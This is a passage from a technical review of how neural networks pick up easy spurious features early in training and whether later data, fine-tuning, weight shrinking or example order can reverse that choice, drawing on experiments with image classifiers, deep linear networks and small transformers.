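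The delay changed little with the minority fraction until the fraction fell below 0.2, then increased steeply. (The paper uses λ, the share of examples on which the features agree, so 0.2 here corresponds to λ = 0.8.) *Complexity Matters* suggests two reasons for this threshold. The spurious feature gets the stronger gradient at the start of training only if it agrees with the label often enough, and units that have learned it are harder to change when that agreement is high.

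A formula in the same paper may explain much of the threshold by itself. If one part of the network has already fully exploited the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature in the rest of the network is

4λ(1 − λ)

times what it would be without a spurious correlation. This is the same leftover push as before, divided by its starting value of one half. It equals 0.64 at λ = 0.2, 0.36 at 0.1 and 0.04 at 0.01. Learning would thus take 1.6 times, 2.8 times and 25 times as long. A smooth curve of this shape looks like a threshold when one plots it, since almost all of the slowdown happens at small values of λ.

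Even with a minority fraction of 1%, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. This is the clearest evidence that an early preference for the spurious feature can be reversed. But the network was trained on new examples throughout, so it kept encountering conflict examples it had never seen.

Hidden units whose weights on the spurious inputs rose sharply early in training kept those weights, and the core feature emerged in the other units. *Complexity Matters* gives a reason that fits the analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar. In an idealised network, a unit gets no gradient towards the core inputs if its weight on every spurious input exceeds the sum of its weights on the core inputs. A very small network might therefore have no units left to learn the core feature, even with conflict examples in every batch.

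Image networks show a similar division, at least in their last hidden layer. Retraining the last layer once for the core feature and once for the spurious one shows which units are used for each. In a network trained on bird photographs, 135 units had substantial weights for the bird, 72 for the background, and only 6 for both. This separation helps explain why changing only the last layer can alter a network's answers.

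### What remains of the spurious feature

Even after learning the core feature, the networks in both papers usually retained the spurious one. In *Complexity Matters*, a penalty on large weights did not change this.

The loss function explains why. Suppose that the core feature contributes *C* to the output for the correct label, while the spurious feature adds *S* on agreeing examples and subtracts *S* on conflict examples. The average loss is then

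(1 − λ) log(1 + e<sup>−(*C*+*S*)</sup>) + λ log(1 + e<sup>−(*C*−*S*)</sup>).

When *C* is zero, the best value of *S* is *g*, the ceiling from the previous calculation. As *C* grows, the best *S* falls, but never below *g*/2. This follows from minimising the loss for a large *C*. *Complexity Matters* states that *S* goes to zero in the limit, but only its share of the output does. With λ = 0.05, for instance, the spurious contribution falls from 2.94 towards 1.47, while the core contribution can grow without limit.

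Such a network gets every conflict example right, but with less confidence than on agreeing examples. If blur in an image later weakened the core feature, for example, the spurious feature could determine the answer again. Conflict tests on clean images would not reveal this.

### When the training set is limited

Most real training sets are finite, and networks go through them many times. When *Complexity Matters* trained networks on a fixed set of 20,000 examples of the parity task, many runs ended with little reliance on the core feature. The result depended heavily on the random starting weights. Results were more consistent on the staircase task, but there too a smaller minority fraction led to worse final performance.

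Memorisation is a likely reason. With a minority fraction of 1%, a set of 20,000 examples contains 200 conflict examples. A network can use the random inputs to learn the right answer for each of these individually. Their residual error then falls close to zero, and so does the gradient towards the core feature. The network has almost perfect accuracy on its training set but still follows the spurious feature on new conflict examples. More training would do very little, however high the learning rate. The calculated catch-up times assume that the network never memorises the conflict examples.

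Results on images were also mixed. *Complexity Matters* used pictures that combined an easy object, such as a digit, with a photograph of a car or truck that determined the label. The dataset had only 10,000 such photographs and a minority fraction of 5%. Networks that started from random weights never reached a core correlation of 0.9, though a harder spurious object lowered the correlation less. With the bird photographs, a network that started from random weights failed to learn the birds at all. Networks pretrained on a large general image collection depended much less on the spurious feature throughout, presumably because they didn't have to learn the core feature from scratch.

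### How much data the better feature needs

The size of the training set is the main variable in a third approach. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to write down the training labels in as few bits as possible. One first has to describe a model, which costs a fixed number of bits, and then correct its mistakes, which costs a certain number of bits per example. For *N* examples the total is

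cost of the model + *N* · (cost per label).

A simple feature has a low fixed cost, and a more predictive one has a lower cost per label. The more complex feature therefore becomes the cheaper choice once

*N* > (difference in model cost) / (difference in cost per label).

Suppose, for illustration, that a model that uses colour takes 200 bits to describe and one that uses shape takes 5,000, which is 4,800 more. If colour is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.286 bits per label, while shape needs no correction. The total description is then shorter with shape after 4,800/0.286, or about 16,800, examples. If colour is right 99% of the time, the corrections take only 0.081 bits per label, and the total is shorter with shape only after about 59,000 examples.

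Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network in practice, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns a feature when no other feature is informative. They train new networks on increasingly large training sets and add up the extra loss on upcoming examples until the network has converged. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. This gives a measure of availability that avoids the circularity of inferring it from which feature a network uses when features compete.

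In tests of this account, networks had to sort handwritten digits into small and large ones. The images were also coloured, and the colour often matched the label. Networks trained on small sets relied on colour, while those trained on large sets relied on the shape of the digit. In another series, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network could use it only by memorising many arbitrary patterns. Networks trained on intermediate-sized sets used the digit, and those trained on larger sets used the watermark. This change was worse in practice, because the watermark would be useless on images from elsewhere. More data favours the more predictive feature, whether or not it is the one people want.

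The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all settings. Colour lost its advantage at smaller training set sizes when it was noisier, and a larger collection of watermarks delayed the switch to the watermark. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually and used both features in between. This difference is unsurprising, because the theory covers only models that use only one feature.

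The account predicts only which feature a network relies on at the end of training. Each data point is a separate network that started from random weights, so the experiments don't show any network giving up colour during training. A network that has already learned colour might need more examples to switch to shape than a fresh network needs to settle on shape. Training a single network while adding examples, and comparing it with fresh networks trained on the same number, would directly measure how many extra examples, if any, the early preference for colour makes necessary.

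### Changes of strategy late in training

In language models, one strategy can replace another within a single training run. A transformer can answer a question by using examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or by recalling what it has stored in its weights during training. In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can appear early in training and later give way to answers from the weights, even though the network could have kept using in-context learning.

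Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, reproduced this with 1,623 kinds of handwritten character, each labelled 0 or 1. The prompt showed two characters with their labels, then asked for the label of a third image, which always showed one of the same two characters. A small transformer could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it. To find out which it did, Ku and colleagues used prompts with randomly reassigned labels, which work like conflict examples because copying and remembering often lead to different answers.

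When the true labels stayed the same throughout training, the network first copied labels from the prompt, because copying is easy for a transformer to learn and memorising 1,623 labels takes much longer. If the prompt labels were sometimes wrong, memory was the better predictor, and the network gradually shifted to it over 50,000 steps. If the prompt labels were always right, copying made no errors for memory to correct, and the network still relied mainly on copying at the end of the run.

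This is close to the difference between training colour and shape with conflict examples and without them. A better strategy can replace an easier one if the easier one leaves errors. If it leaves none, being equally good isn't enough. (The learning rate shrank during these runs, so a much longer run with a higher rate might still show a late shift.)

The opposite order can also occur. In another task, the network had to predict a point on a sine wave after seeing ten other points. It first used an approximation stored in its weights and only later learned to use the prompt. At every training step, the wave's height and position moved a fifth of the way towards new random values. This rule never changed, so new kinds of data did not cause the late switch.

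Ku and colleagues then measured how hard each strategy is to learn by adding up the loss during training on data that strongly favoured it. This is essentially the measure that Marty and colleagues use for features. In both tasks, the network adopted the easier strategy first. To check that difficulty determined the order, Ku and colleagues reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which makes memorising much easier. The network now relied on memorised labels first and later switched to the labels in the prompt. In this experiment, prompt labels were correct 95% of the time and each character's true label flipped about once every 2,000 steps, so memorised labels gradually went out of date.

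These results are consistent with a general pattern in which a network first learns the strategy that is easiest to learn and can later learn one that predicts better. According to Ku and colleagues, a second paper by Singh and colleagues (2025) is one of a group of studies that also link transience to how fast a network acquires each strategy. Most of this evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and the strategies are more like separate algorithms than colour and shape in an image.

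### When "settled early" means permanent

For a given training set, an early preference is permanent if the network no longer makes errors that only the better feature could remove. This happens when the training data contains no conflict examples or the network has memorised them. The preference can also be permanent if the network is too small to have any units left for the better feature. Otherwise it changes slowly, and the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the minority fraction.

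A shrinking learning rate can nevertheless stop the core feature from ever catching up. In the catch-up formula, time is the sum of the learning rates of all steps. If the learning rate shrinks by 3% every epoch, this sum can never exceed the equivalent of about 33 epochs at the starting rate. With a starting rate of 0.01 and 100 steps per epoch, the limit is 33 units of time. That is enough at a minority fraction of 0.1, where the core feature needs 12.6 units, or 25 including the rise of the spurious feature, but far too little at a minority fraction of 0.01, where 59 units are needed. Under this schedule the second network would keep relying on the spurious feature however long it trained, even though its data and weights would allow it to change.

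## Can changing the data or the training procedure later reverse the choice?

When the training data stay the same, a network stops relying on an easy feature only if that feature keeps causing errors. New data can cause errors that the old data did not, even in a network that had stopped learning. But if the network already handles the new data correctly, there are no errors for training to correct.

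### Filling in a matrix

Kleinman and colleagues studied this with a task that has a single right answer. The network is given some of the entries in a matrix, a table of numbers with 100 rows and 100 columns, and must fill in the rest. This is possible because the matrix has a low rank. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same list of 100 numbers. A matrix of rank 5 is the sum of five matrices of rank 1.

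Kleinman and colleagues trained a deep linear network to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, with the product of its layers giving the completed matrix. The strength of each pattern in that matrix follows essentially the same growth law as the strength of a pathway, so strong patterns grow faster than weak ones, and a network with small starting weights tends to find a solution made of few patterns. The researchers first trained the network on a matrix of rank 10, then replaced it with one of rank 5 and trained for another 30,000 epochs. They kept the learning rate and the set of visible entries the same throughout.

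With three layers and 2,000 visible entries, the network still found a low-rank solution and filled in the hidden entries well if the first stage ended by about epoch 10,000, before it had learned many patterns. After a longer first stage, it kept extra patterns and filled in the hidden entries worse. With 4,000 visible entries, it ended up with exactly five patterns no matter how long the first stage lasted.

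A rough count of free parameters, which is not in the paper, suggests why. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank *r* has *r*(200 − *r*) free parameters, or 975 for rank 5. A network that keeps its ten old patterns and adds five new ones has rank 15 and 2,775 free parameters. Many such matrices fit 2,000 visible entries perfectly, and gradient descent stops at the first one it reaches, which still contains much of the old solution. With 4,000 visible entries, there are more entries to fit than free parameters, so the extra patterns cause errors on those entries that training can remove. The count also fits the result for 3,000 visible entries, where the first stage did no lasting harm either.

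The order of the tasks also mattered. Starting with a matrix of rank 2, or with a different matrix of rank 5, did no harm. A network that has learned too few patterns makes errors on the visible entries, and correcting them teaches it the missing patterns. But surplus patterns can remain in the hidden entries, where errors don't count in training.

The first stage did not affect a network with one layer, but only because that network never learned to fill in hidden entries. Each entry is a separate weight, and the weights for hidden entries keep their random starting values. Without the first stage, the error was 0.795 at depth 1, 0.053 at depth 2 and 0.0001 at depth 3. The deeper networks were more sensitive to the first stage, and their error also had more room to rise because it was lower without that stage.

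The learning rate was constant, so a decaying schedule can't explain the lasting harm. The superfluous patterns are permanent for the same reason that the split between pathways is. A penalty on large weights might still remove them slowly, because in a deep linear network it favours solutions with fewer patterns.

### Removing a feature or making it unreliable

Someone who wants a network to stop using colour could continue training it on grey images or randomly coloured ones. Both make colour useless as a predictor, but they have very different effects.

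Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to show when further training can change the weight on a learned cue. The gradient from each example is the residual error multiplied by the input, so training can change the weights only in directions that occur in the new inputs. If a cue is absent from all of them, its weight does not change.

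The small model with colour and shape shows how much this matters. Suppose that both signals are equally strong, that colour contributes 10 to the output after long training on images where it was always right, and that shape contributes nothing yet. On grey images, colour's weight does not change. Shape's contribution *a* grows at the rate 1/(1 + e<sup>*a*</sup>), and the network follows shape on coloured conflict images only once *a* exceeds 10. This takes 10 + e<sup>10</sup> − 1, or about 22,000, units of time, where time is again the sum of the learning rates of all steps. With random colours, half of the images are conflict examples, and their large residuals both raise shape's contribution and lower colour's. The two contributions become equal after only 11 units.

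Salman and colleagues found the same contrast in image networks. They put a small yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the whole dataset, and adapted it to other tasks whose images had no square. Then they measured how often adding the square made the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Networks originally trained with the square made more of these errors, both when only the last layer was retrained and, to a lesser extent, when all layers were. When the square appeared at random in the new training images, retraining all layers removed the association, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

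Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the original network more sensitive to it, but this had no clear relation to how much sensitivity survived the new training. That fits the linear example, in which the weight on a cue absent from the new data survives whatever its size.

Networks trained on ordinary images can also keep relying on a feature after the training data changes. In one experiment, a network was first trained on images in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After further training on images without people, a person in the picture still strongly influenced its choice between dog and cat. Training on ImageNet has a similar effect, since yellow circles are typical of its tennis balls. Networks that Salman and colleagues adapted from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 were sensitive to a yellow circle, although CIFAR-10 has no tennis balls, while networks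 trained only on CIFAR-10 were not.

### Boxes that reveal the class

Lubana and colleagues examine the same problem more closely. They vary one property of the input at a time, such as the background, and call a network invariant to that property if its loss doesn't rise. They consider two networks to use the same mechanisms if they are invariant to the same properties.

In their main test, they added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to between 60% and 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, in a position that always matched the image's class. The other images had no box. They then fine-tuned the networks, meaning they continued the training, on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks originally trained with boxes on 60% of the images. In the last column, the box matches a different class from the picture, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the box,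 so high values show reliance on the box.

| Procedure | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network recognised three quarters of the pictures without a box, but it still classified pictures by the box whenever there was one. It had already learned to recognise pictures from the 40% of its original training images that had no box. The clean images used for fine-tuning therefore produced few errors, and the box caused none of them.

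If this explanation is right, networks that had seen boxes on more of their images should change more, because they would know less about the pictures themselves and make more errors on clean images. In this setting, the networks that relied most on the boxes were indeed the easiest to change. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the figure in the last column falls from 83.4% to 46.6% as the original share of images with boxes rises from 60% to 90%. A network trained with a box on every image had learned nothing about the pictures, and even a low learning rate changed its mechanisms.

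The other exception was a high learning rate, which did make fine-tuned networks invariant to the box. Similarly, resetting the learning rate repaired most of the damage from blur in Pawlak's experiments. In a linear classifier, no learning rate could do this with images that lack the cue. A deep network uses the same weights to process the box and the picture, so large steps that change the picture features probably also disrupt the response to the box. Lubana and colleagues warn that such steps also distort useful features from the original training, and that fine-tuning then needs about as much data as training from scratch.

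Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the loss. The first pushes the loss on images with boxes up to a set value at a random point on the straight line between the current and original weights, which drives the network out of its old region. The second makes the average activity for each class in the last hidden layer similar for images with and without boxes. On CIFAR-10, this nearly eliminated reliance on the box. When the picture was replaced, only 8.75% of answers matched the box, about what guessing would give.

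It was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together encode the class. For networks trained with boxes on 90% of their images, accuracy afterwards was 28.5% without a box and 72.9% with one, so they still relied heavily on the box.

The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because that method uses the original images with boxes as well as the clean ones. Someone who has both could move the boxes to random positions and fine-tune all layers on the resulting images. The comparison doesn't include this option, although it is close to what worked for the yellow square.

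### When the other feature becomes the better predictor

The most informative switching experiment would make the rival feature the better predictor at a different step *k* in each run, then plot the network's final reliance on each feature against *k*. No published study appears to have done this. The matrix experiments vary the length of the first stage, but they measure error on hidden entries rather than a choice between two features. Two other studies track which feature the network relies on, but each uses only one switching time.

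Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, modelled an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots. At first the colour of the dots was random. Later, without any announcement, it began to indicate the right answer. Motion remained informative too, but it was hard to see on many trials. The networks received motion and colour as two numbers, *x*<sub>m</sub> and *x*<sub>c</sub>, and their answer was the sign of

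*g*<sub>m</sub>*w*<sub>m</sub>*x*<sub>m</sub> + *g*<sub>c</sub>*w*<sub>c</sub>*x*<sub>c</sub>

plus some noise. Each input had a weight *w* and a gate *g*, both adjustable, and a penalty pushed the gates towards zero. The learning rate was constant, and each update contained random noise.

The networks trained for 800 trials in which colour was random, then 500 in which it was informative. Of 99 networks, 46 switched abruptly to using colour, on average 175 trials after it became informative. In the noisiest motion condition, these networks reached 83% accuracy over the last 500 trials, compared with 64% for the others. With a hidden layer of 48 units, only 18 of 99 switched abruptly.

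The update rule helps explain why some networks switched and others did not. The colour gate grows only if *x*<sub>c</sub> · *w*<sub>c</sub> · error exceeds the penalty of 0.07. With a colour signal of 0.22 and an error of 1, the weight has to be above about 0.32. The weight has no penalty, but it receives almost no gradient while the gate is close to zero, so it changes mainly through noise. Chance therefore partly determines whether it crosses the threshold within 500 trials. Löwe and colleagues did not see this pattern, in which only some networks switch and do so after a delay, when they removed the penalty or applied it to the squared gates. The networks that stayed with motion may only have needed more time, since every run ended 500 trials after the change.

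Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on images in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with ten textures, one for each class, and controlled how often the texture matched the photograph. Two convolutional networks trained first on images with a fixed share of matching textures, then on images where the texture was a highly reliable guide to the class. The table shows the percentage of conflict images, in which the texture and photograph indicated different classes, that the networks classified by texture.

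| Matching textures in the first stage | Before the change | 1 epoch after | 48 epochs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 6.8 | 82.7 | 100 |
| 25% | 29.0 | 94.1 | 100 |
| 50% | 55.8 | 98.1 | 100 |
| 75% | 74.7 | 99.4 | 100 |

One epoch of training after the change reversed the choice almost completely. The first stage still had an effect after that epoch, but none after 48 epochs. Before the change, however, even the networks trained with random textures recognised the object in only 30.5% of conflict images. Objects left most of the labels unexplained, so learning to use texture could remove many errors.

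Early training had a longer effect when Park and colleagues used textured handwritten digits. They first trained a small convolutional network with either 25% or 75% of textures matching the digit, then trained it for one epoch with informative textures. Afterwards, the network still classified 63.3% of conflict images correctly by shape in the 25% condition, compared with 12.5% in the 75% condition. A small attention-based network got 95.4% right in the 25% condition. Digits are easier to recognise than the objects in photographs, so the networks probably had fewer errors left that they could correct by using texture. The digit dataset is also much smaller than CIFAR-10, so an epoch probably has far fewer steps.

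Both studies make the easier feature the better predictor. The opposite case, where a network has to give up an easy feature for a harder one, matters more in practice. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) tested something close to it in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise another attribute, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference in false alarm rates between men and women.

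With 1,024 new images, the original training made the network more biased on 4 of 11 attributes, compared with networks that had first learned other attributes. The extra bias disappeared with more data, at around 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Bias persisted more when the new attribute was harder to see than a person's gender and when gender predicted it better in the new data.

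The mix of images used for fine-tuning also mattered. Wang and Russakovsky took a network that had learned general image features without labels and fine-tuned it to detect bags under the eyes. When only 20% of the people with bags in the fine-tuning images were women, the network's false alarm rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the share of women to 30% cut the difference to 27 points with no loss of performance. Raising it to 40% cut the difference to 5 points, but performance fell from 0.88 to 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

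Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most layers. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also persisted when Salman and colleagues trained every layer on images without the cue. Wang and Russakovsky, in contrast, used faces of both men and women, so a network that relied on gender made errors that training could correct.

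### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer on a small, balanced set of images, such as one that shows waterbirds on land as often as on water. With the other layers frozen, this is a linear classification problem with a bowl-shaped loss, so the old last-layer weights can't keep training from reaching the best solution. On standard tests, including the bird photographs, the method matched or beat more elaborate ones.

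The poor result of last-layer retraining in the box experiment doesn't contradict this. Lubana and colleagues retrained the last layer on images without boxes, but the original method depends on images in which the two features disagree. If no image has a box, the errors don't push the last layer to reduce the influence of units that respond to boxes.

Park and colleagues tested how much the last layer can change by training only a linear classifier on frozen features from six pretrained networks, and on raw pixels, using CIFAR-10 images with added textures. When texture didn't predict the label in training, the classifiers were right on average for 56.9% of images whose texture conflicted with the object. When texture predicted the label perfectly, they were right for 11.4% and followed the texture on 85.5%. The same frozen features could support either choice, so retraining the last layer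 can install a shortcut or remove one, depending on whether texture predicts the label in the new images.

The method can't recover a feature that the frozen layers don't supply. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) tests a related approach, switching off parts of a trained network to leave a subnetwork that relies less on the spurious feature. In one test, the background colour of handwritten digits agreed with the label on 99.9% of training images. On images where colour was uninformative, the full network scored 10%, the same as random guessing among ten digits, and the best subnetwork scored 15.7%. Another method that used unbiased images to select a subnetwork also failed. Fine-tuning the subnetwork's weights improved the result considerably, so the weights could still learn the digits. The subnetworks' low accuracy before fine-tuning is limited evidence that the original network had no information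 about digits, because a probe can sometimes extract information that switching off units does not expose.

Balanced images are often unavailable because nobody has labelled the spurious feature. Some methods work without such labels. Networks tend to learn the spurious feature first, so these methods use an early stage of training to find likely conflict examples and give them more influence later. *Complexity Matters* finds that a network can learn the spurious and core features in overlapping phases. In that case, no early stopping point cleanly separates the conflict examples from the others.

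### Starting again from shrunken weights

Warm starting means continuing training from already trained weights instead of starting from random ones. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of an image dataset and then on all of it. These networks did worse on test images than networks trained on the full set from the start, even though both fitted the training images about equally well. Both halves came from the same source, so warm starting can hurt even when the same feature remains the better predictor.

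Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues. Shrinking makes the network less confident, so the examples it has already learned produce errors again. In several settings, this restored most of the lost accuracy and still took less training than starting afresh. (Some methods in reinforcement learning go further and reset part of the network to random values.)

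Ash and Adams measured accuracy rather than reliance on a feature, but the growth law predicts how reliance would change. In the earlier example with pathways of four layers, A ended with a strength of 9.905 and B with 0.095. Multiplying all weights by 0.6 multiplies each strength by 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 0.13, which leaves A at 1.28 and B at 0.012. A is still over 100 times as strong as B and dominates again when training resumes on the same data. B then ends at 0.014, below its earlier 0.095. The added noise could change this only if it were large compared with the remaining weights.

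Shrinking the weights is much more useful when the data change too. In the small model where colour contributes 10 and shape nothing, halving the weights reduces colour's contribution to 5. With random colours, the time shape takes to match colour's contribution then falls from 11 units to 6. On grey images it falls from about 22,000 to about 150, because shape no longer has to reach 10, where the model is so confident that shape's gradient almost vanishes. Shrinking should therefore help most when the new data lack the old cue rather than randomise it, although real networks may not behave like this model.

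### Using a feature less and removing it

Retraining only the last layer leaves the old feature in the representation, and training the full network can leave it there too. In both cases, the network can return to using the old feature if it starts to predict the labels again.

Researchers can remove the spurious feature from the input to a network's last layers without retraining the network. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits the activity inside a frozen network into directions, called concepts, and looks for those that carry the feature, without using labels for it. Suppressing these concepts substantially improved accuracy on the groups the network classified worst in datasets of bird and face photographs. The earlier layers still compute the feature, so undoing the suppression would bring it back.

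Training can also weaken the old feature itself if something penalizes features that the network doesn't need. The penalty on the gates did this in Löwe and colleagues' networks. At the end of training, the motion gate averaged 0.2 in networks that had switched to colour and 0.5 in the others, even though motion still predicted the answer. The second term in Lubana and colleagues' method also acts on the representation, but the activity for individual images may still carry a trace of the box even when the class averages are equal.

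A probe can show whether any trace of the old feature is left if it is trained on images in which that feature predicts the label and the other feature does not. The network's next task determines whether a remaining trace is a fault. For example, a bird classifier that has lost all information about backgrounds would have to relearn them before it could recognise habitats.

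## Is there one critical period for a network or one for each feature?

The blur experiments by Achille and colleagues suggest that a whole network passes through a single sensitive stage, after which changes in the data come too late to alter any feature. In deep linear networks, however, a block midway through training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. If that holds generally, each feature has its own sensitive stage, which comes whenever that feature forms.

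To tell the two hypotheses apart, an experimenter needs two features that form at different times. Suppose a network normally learns colour between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and shape between steps 20,000 and 25,000. The experimenter disrupts one of them for 1,000 steps, trains normally afterwards, and measures how well the finished network has learned it. Repeating this with different starting steps gives a curve for each feature, showing how much harm a disruption causes at each point in training. If the network has a single critical period, both curves drop to zero at the same early step. If each feature has its own, a disruption at step 20,000 still harms shape but no longer harms colour.

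Blurring images degrades many features at once, and most of them probably form during the same stretch of training, when accuracy climbs fastest, so it can't show whether each feature has its own critical period. An experiment that tests this would also have to keep the learning rate constant, because a shrinking rate makes every feature harder to change at the same time, which looks like a single critical period.

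Testing whether each feature has its own critical period is harder when features depend on one another. If a network learns edges at step 500 and builds shape out of them, disrupting the edges also harms shape. Shape would then appear to have an early critical period even if its own comes later.

### Steering a solution by the order of examples

LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that each feature has its own critical learning period. LeDoux defines this period as the stretch of training when the feature is forming and the order of the training examples influences it most.

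LeDoux trained four small transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,972 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 9,973. The networks had the same starting weights and trained on the same 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, differing only in the order in which they saw them.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99 | 99.5% | 487 |
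| Random, but the same in every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| Newly shuffled in every epoch | 0.3% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% (guessing) | 5,000 |

Order matters because each training step moves the weights to a place where the next batch has a different gradient. Suppose batch A pulls a weight towards 1, batch B pulls it towards −1 three times as hard, and the learning rate is 0.1. Starting from 0, training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.23. Training on B first takes it to −0.3 and then to −0.17. In general, after a step on A, the gradient on B is approximately

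∇*L*<sub>B</sub>(*w*) − *η* *H*<sub>B</sub> ∇*L*<sub>A</sub>(*w*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *H*<sub>B</sub> is the matrix that describes the curvature of B's loss. According to LeDoux, the second term mostly cancels out over time when the order keeps changing, but accumulates when the same order repeats.

The task suits a study of competing features because it has many equivalent solutions. A network can place each number on a circle and add angles instead of numbers. The frequency *F* is the number of times the position goes round the circle as one counts from 0 to 9,972. In principle any *F* from 1 to 4,986 would work, but the network combines several for precision.

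With the first order in the table, *F* = 101 was already the strongest frequency by epoch 3. This order favours 101 because consecutive examples lie at almost the same point on the circle, so their gradients tend to agree. The sorted list begins 0, 99, 198 and so on, and each step of 99 moves the position by 101 × 99/9,973, or 1.003 turns. Sorting by remainders after division by 50 or 150 produced frequencies of 199 and 66, again close to 9,973 divided by the divisor used. All six random seeds led to 101, although each seed changed both the starting weights and the selection of pairs.

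This is good evidence that order can decide which of many equally predictive features a network adopts, but weaker evidence about when the choice becomes fixed. The sorted order repeated in every epoch, so the training data favoured 101 throughout. In the network with a fixed random order, a frequency of 2,205 led by epoch 7, but 3,234 later overtook it even though the data had not changed.

LeDoux also measured how much of each epoch's gradient depended on the order, by comparing it with the gradients from three shuffled epochs. Under the sorted order, the order-dependent part peaked at around epoch 46 and then shrank, which LeDoux interprets as the order losing its influence once the feature has formed. But the size of this part is a poor guide to the order's influence. It averaged 83% of the gradient's squared length under the sorted order and 87% under constant reshuffling, where no particular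 order could have a lasting effect.

The claim that each feature has its own window is a conjecture. The network learned only one kind of representation, and LeDoux expects, but does not show, that a feature forming midway through training would have its window then. Changing the order during a run could test this. Under the sorted order, the frequencies 101 and 202 had become prominent by epoch 21, and 404 followed at epoch 39. The test could switch at epoch 30 to sorting by remainders after division by 50. If each feature has its own window, the network should keep 101 and 202 but add new frequencies related to 199. The learning rate was still about 98% of its starting value at epoch 487, so its decay would hardly affect the result.

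The results may not carry over to other tasks. LeDoux points out that almost any repeated order contains some regularity useful for this kind of arithmetic, and that changing the order also changes which examples share a batch. The detailed measurements come from one seed per order. When LeDoux used the prime 97 and about a quarter of all pairs, even constant reshuffling led to a general solution, and repeated orders were only about 20% faster.

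### Features that last from the first thousand steps

Language models learn many more features over much longer training runs. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through seven saved copies of two Pythia language models, from training step 0 to step 143,000. The models have 160 million and 410 million weights.

Stecher and colleagues found the features with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity at each position in a text as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a firing pattern, meaning the positions where it is active, and a direction, meaning what it adds to the activity there. They trained a separate autoencoder for each copy of the network at each of four layers. They recorded the features' activity at the same 20,000 positions and paired features from successive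 copies so that the total correlation was as high as possible. They did not count a pair as the same feature if its correlation was below 0.5.

After step 0, 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one stayed stable in at least four of the six copies. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of these features were present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. About a third were already weakly active in the untrained networks.

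The definition guarantees some of this early formation. Only four copies date from step 40,000 or later, so a feature that first appears after that step can't qualify, however important it becomes. The group therefore can't show whether features that first appear in the last 70% of training have their own critical periods.

To test how much the models need these features, Stecher and colleagues removed the whole group from all four layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this with removing two other groups of about the same size. For this comparison, they had arranged the features in a hierarchy, where feature A is above feature B if A is active at a large share of the positions where B is active.

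| Features removed | Rise in loss, smaller model | Rise in loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting, at the top of the hierarchy | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Shorter-lived, at the top of the hierarchy | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| At the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Removing the long-lasting features did the most damage in both models, but in the smaller model the 95% confidence intervals for the first two groups overlap considerably (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). In the larger model, removing features at the bottom of the hierarchy did more damage than removing the shorter-lived ones at the top, so a feature's position in the hierarchy alone doesn't predict its importance.

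The damage in the smaller model came almost entirely from 19 of the 51 features. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91, with a very wide interval, while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001. Many of the 19 respond to unreadable characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and similar by-products of text encoding. The other 32 include recognisable features, such as one for words that open a sentence. The early features that matter most in this test seem to handle basic text processing, and it is unclear whether they ever competed with anything.

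Nor were the features completely fixed by step 1,000. Their firing patterns already resembled the final ones, but their directions changed a great deal. Putting the directions from step 1,000 back into the finished models raised the loss by 0.96 and 0.61, slightly more than removing the features altogether. (The rest of the network had also changed by then, so old directions might fit badly even if the features' role had stayed the same.)

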